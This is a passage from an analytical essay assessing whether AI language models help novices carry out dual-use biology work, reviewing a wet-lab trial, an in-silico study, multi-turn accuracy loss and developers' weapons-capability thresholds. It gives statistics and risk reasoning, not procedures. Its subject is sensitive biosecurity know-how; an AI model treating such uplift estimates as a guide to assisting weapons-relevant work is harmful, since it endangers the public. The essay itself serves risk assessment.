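| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
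| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The largest difference was in growing cells, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, and this difference was significant. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. But Hong and colleagues didn't adjust for testing several tasks, so one significant result in a subgroup isn't strong evidence.

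For the core sequence, the trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect but almost no evidence against a moderate one. Before the trial, the researchers expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. The actual rates were much lower, so a different outcome for one or two people could reverse the order of the groups. If models had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. It would have detected a tripling of the odds 73% of the time.

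Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that language models make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 (a modest handicap) to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive. They devised this analysis after the trial, when low completion rates had made the planned one uninformative. Language models probably provide a small benefit, but that conclusion could easily be wrong.

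Partial progress points the same way. When the researchers split four of the tasks into steps, the group with models had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17, presumably because it divides the tasks into fewer steps.) This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so a few able people can put their group ahead at many steps.

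The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance and kept the assessors blind, so it is hard to see how the funding could have produced the result. A developer that cites the trial as reassurance should still mention its limited ability to detect an effect.

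### What the records show about follow-up questions

Participants with access to models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes. Each sent roughly 900 over the whole trial. Most safety tests, by contrast, use conversations of only five questions.

The main results give the number of prompts, tokens and uploaded images, but don't separate follow-up questions from opening ones, so it's unclear how much of the help depended on conversation history. People who used more tokens were somewhat more likely to succeed at growing cells, but the link is uncertain (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73). Heavy users may also have been people who were struggling, which would hide a real benefit.

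The transcripts are more informative about the third factor. The models readily gave participants step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For assembling DNA, participants needed the models to analyse sequences and recommend supplies. The models' answers on both were relevant and specific but often wrong. Participants with models sent in their first request for supplies sooner than those without, but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate.

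Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. This fits the data, but they didn't test it. It also complicates the idea that conversation history matters most for people with basic training, because they are the least able to notice when the model has built on a mistake.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people who had models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them increasingly thought that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource.

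Researchers could use the records to test the effect of context directly, without any dangerous prompts. They could take a sample of real follow-up questions about harmless laboratory work, send each to a model with and without the earlier turns, and have specialists grade the answers for accuracy without knowing which ones the model gave with the earlier turns.

### Novices at a computer

Models seem much more helpful when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

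The 4.16 is an odds ratio, although the paper describes the result as 4.16 times more accurate. Starting from 5% accuracy, or odds of 1 to 19, an odds ratio of 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, which is roughly 3.5 times as high. That is still a large effect, and the odds ratio's interval (2.63 to 6.87) is far from 1.

Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The comparison favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no models. On most sets, the best model working alone did better than novices using models, which means many novices must have rejected good answers or failed to obtain them.

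This pattern reversed on one set, Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Novices with models scored 27.8% on it, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. The researchers take this as a sign that going back and forth with a model helps. It might, but some participants found questions from this set posted in full online, which is a simpler explanation for part of the gap.

People with models also tended to score higher as they worked, while the control group's scores hardly changed. The number of attempts could again explain this, since more time means more questions to more models. Access to models also made participants more likely to correct a major error, by an estimated 37 percentage points. A language model produced that estimate from the participants' written responses, and the interval runs from about 6 to 67 points, so it is only weak evidence that correction is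 part of the benefit.

The results of the computer study and the laboratory trial are compatible. They used models from about the same time, but the computer study measured whether novices could produce correct answers, while the laboratory trial measured whether they could make something work. A model can help novices a lot with the answers and hardly at all in the laboratory if most failures there come from poor hands-on skill, lack of time or bad luck.

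### Repairing mistakes in conversation

When something goes wrong, a user can describe the problem to a model and get advice that fits it, which a written protocol can't provide. A recipe won't explain why a particular loaf came out dense, but a model may suggest the likely cause if the baker has already described the flour, the oven and the rising time.

A simple calculation shows why repair could matter more than a better first answer. Suppose a job has ten steps and a beginner gets each one right 80% of the time. The chance of completing all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If advice fixes half of the failures, each step succeeds 90% of the time and the whole job about 35% of the time. If it fixes only one failure in ten, the whole job succeeds about 14% of the time, which a trial like Hong and colleagues' would be unlikely to distinguish from 11%.

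To fix a problem, the user must also notice it and describe it well enough, which is difficult for someone who has never seen the job done properly. Photographs might help, but 40% of the participants with access to models in the laboratory trial never uploaded any.

The model may also become less accurate. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, splitting instructions over several turns lowered the scores of 15 models by an average of 39% across six kinds of task, according to the abstract, though a figure caption gives 35%. Most of the loss was in reliability rather than ability. The models could still do well on some attempts, but their results varied much more, and they tended not to recover after a mistake. A model that misdiagnosed a user's failed experiment would likewise tend to stick with the wrong diagnosis.

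The earlier worked example gives an idea of how much this could matter. There, history raised the risk from 2.5% to 16% because it made a vague question clear. If the third factor also fell by 39%, from 0.5 to about 0.3, the risk in conversation would be:

0.4 × 0.8 × 0.305 ≈ 0.098

This risk is just under 10%, still almost four times that of the isolated message. For an explicit question, if history raised the share of on-target answers only from 0.8 to 1 and did not change refusals, the risk would fall from 20% to about 15%. The loss of accuracy could therefore reduce the danger of conversations with people who already know exactly what to ask. Applying the 39% loss here is a rough assumption, because none of the six tasks involved dangerous chemistry or biology.

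How long the loss will last depends on its cause. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models keep their ability but misread what the user wants. They report that a method for correcting this misreading significantly reduces the loss in a range of models. If they are right, developers have a strong commercial reason to fix the defect, and fixing it would also remove some accidental protection. The original 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and no one appears to have published a comparable figure for the strongest models of late 2026.

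### Developers' current judgements

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 concludes that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model falls short of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. In September, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, the threshold for non-novel weapons, but not CB-2.

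The two statements about Mythos 5 are compatible, because a model can save a capable team much work without replacing the rare specialists that CB-2 is about. The CB-1 judgement concerns people with basic training, so it is harder to reconcile with the laboratory trial. But the trial used models more than a year older than Opus 5.5, and it could have missed a moderate effect even with those models. No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so outsiders can't check the CB-1 judgement against laboratory results.

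Waiting for such a trial before adding safeguards would be a mistake. A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that the study took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Developers released four new frontier models during the study. He proposes running trials about every six months to check whether quicker tests still predict anything, and argues that developers should have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed. That plan is sensible for models that a company can restrict later, but it offers little protection once a model's weights are public.

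### Is information the main obstacle?

The trial is good evidence that lack of information isn't what stops most people. About 94% of participants failed to complete the core sequence, even though they had a stocked laboratory, eight weeks, and either the internet alone or the internet plus unfiltered models. Their task was also easier than a real attacker's, because Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some tasks, and didn't ask anyone to join the parts into one continuous project.

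One result from the computer study supports this view. In a long virology exercise, the researchers gave all participants the key published paper. Participants with models scored 53.4% and those without them scored 58.2%, which is not a meaningful difference. A model may add little when people already have the central source. This is weak evidence, though, because the exercise had problems, including a missing part of the instructions and some refusals.

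The opposing case is that people failed partly because they had bad information, which better models could correct without anyone becoming more skilful. In assembling DNA, where models gave no advantage, the transcripts show that models recommended the wrong sequences and supplies. More than half of the novices managed to grow cells with the internet alone, and probably somewhat more did with models, even though the task was supposed to depend on tacit knowledge that people normally learn by working beside an expert. Some of what specialists call skill may be information that nobody had explained clearly enough.

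For planning, the argument that information increasingly matters is the stronger one, because models have quickly become more accurate, while manual skill and access to equipment will improve slowly if at all. But the practical barriers may remain the main obstacle. If a person has a 5% chance of getting past them, perfect information can't raise their overall chance of success above 5%.

Forecasters seem to take a similar view. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to be twice as high if a future repeat of the trial found that models made novices five times as successful. A doubling would follow if a quarter of the present risk rose in proportion to novices' laboratory success and the rest stayed fixed, since 0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. The forecasters may have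 reasoned differently, and nobody can check such a number against experience. But a doubling of that risk would be very serious, even if most novices still failed.
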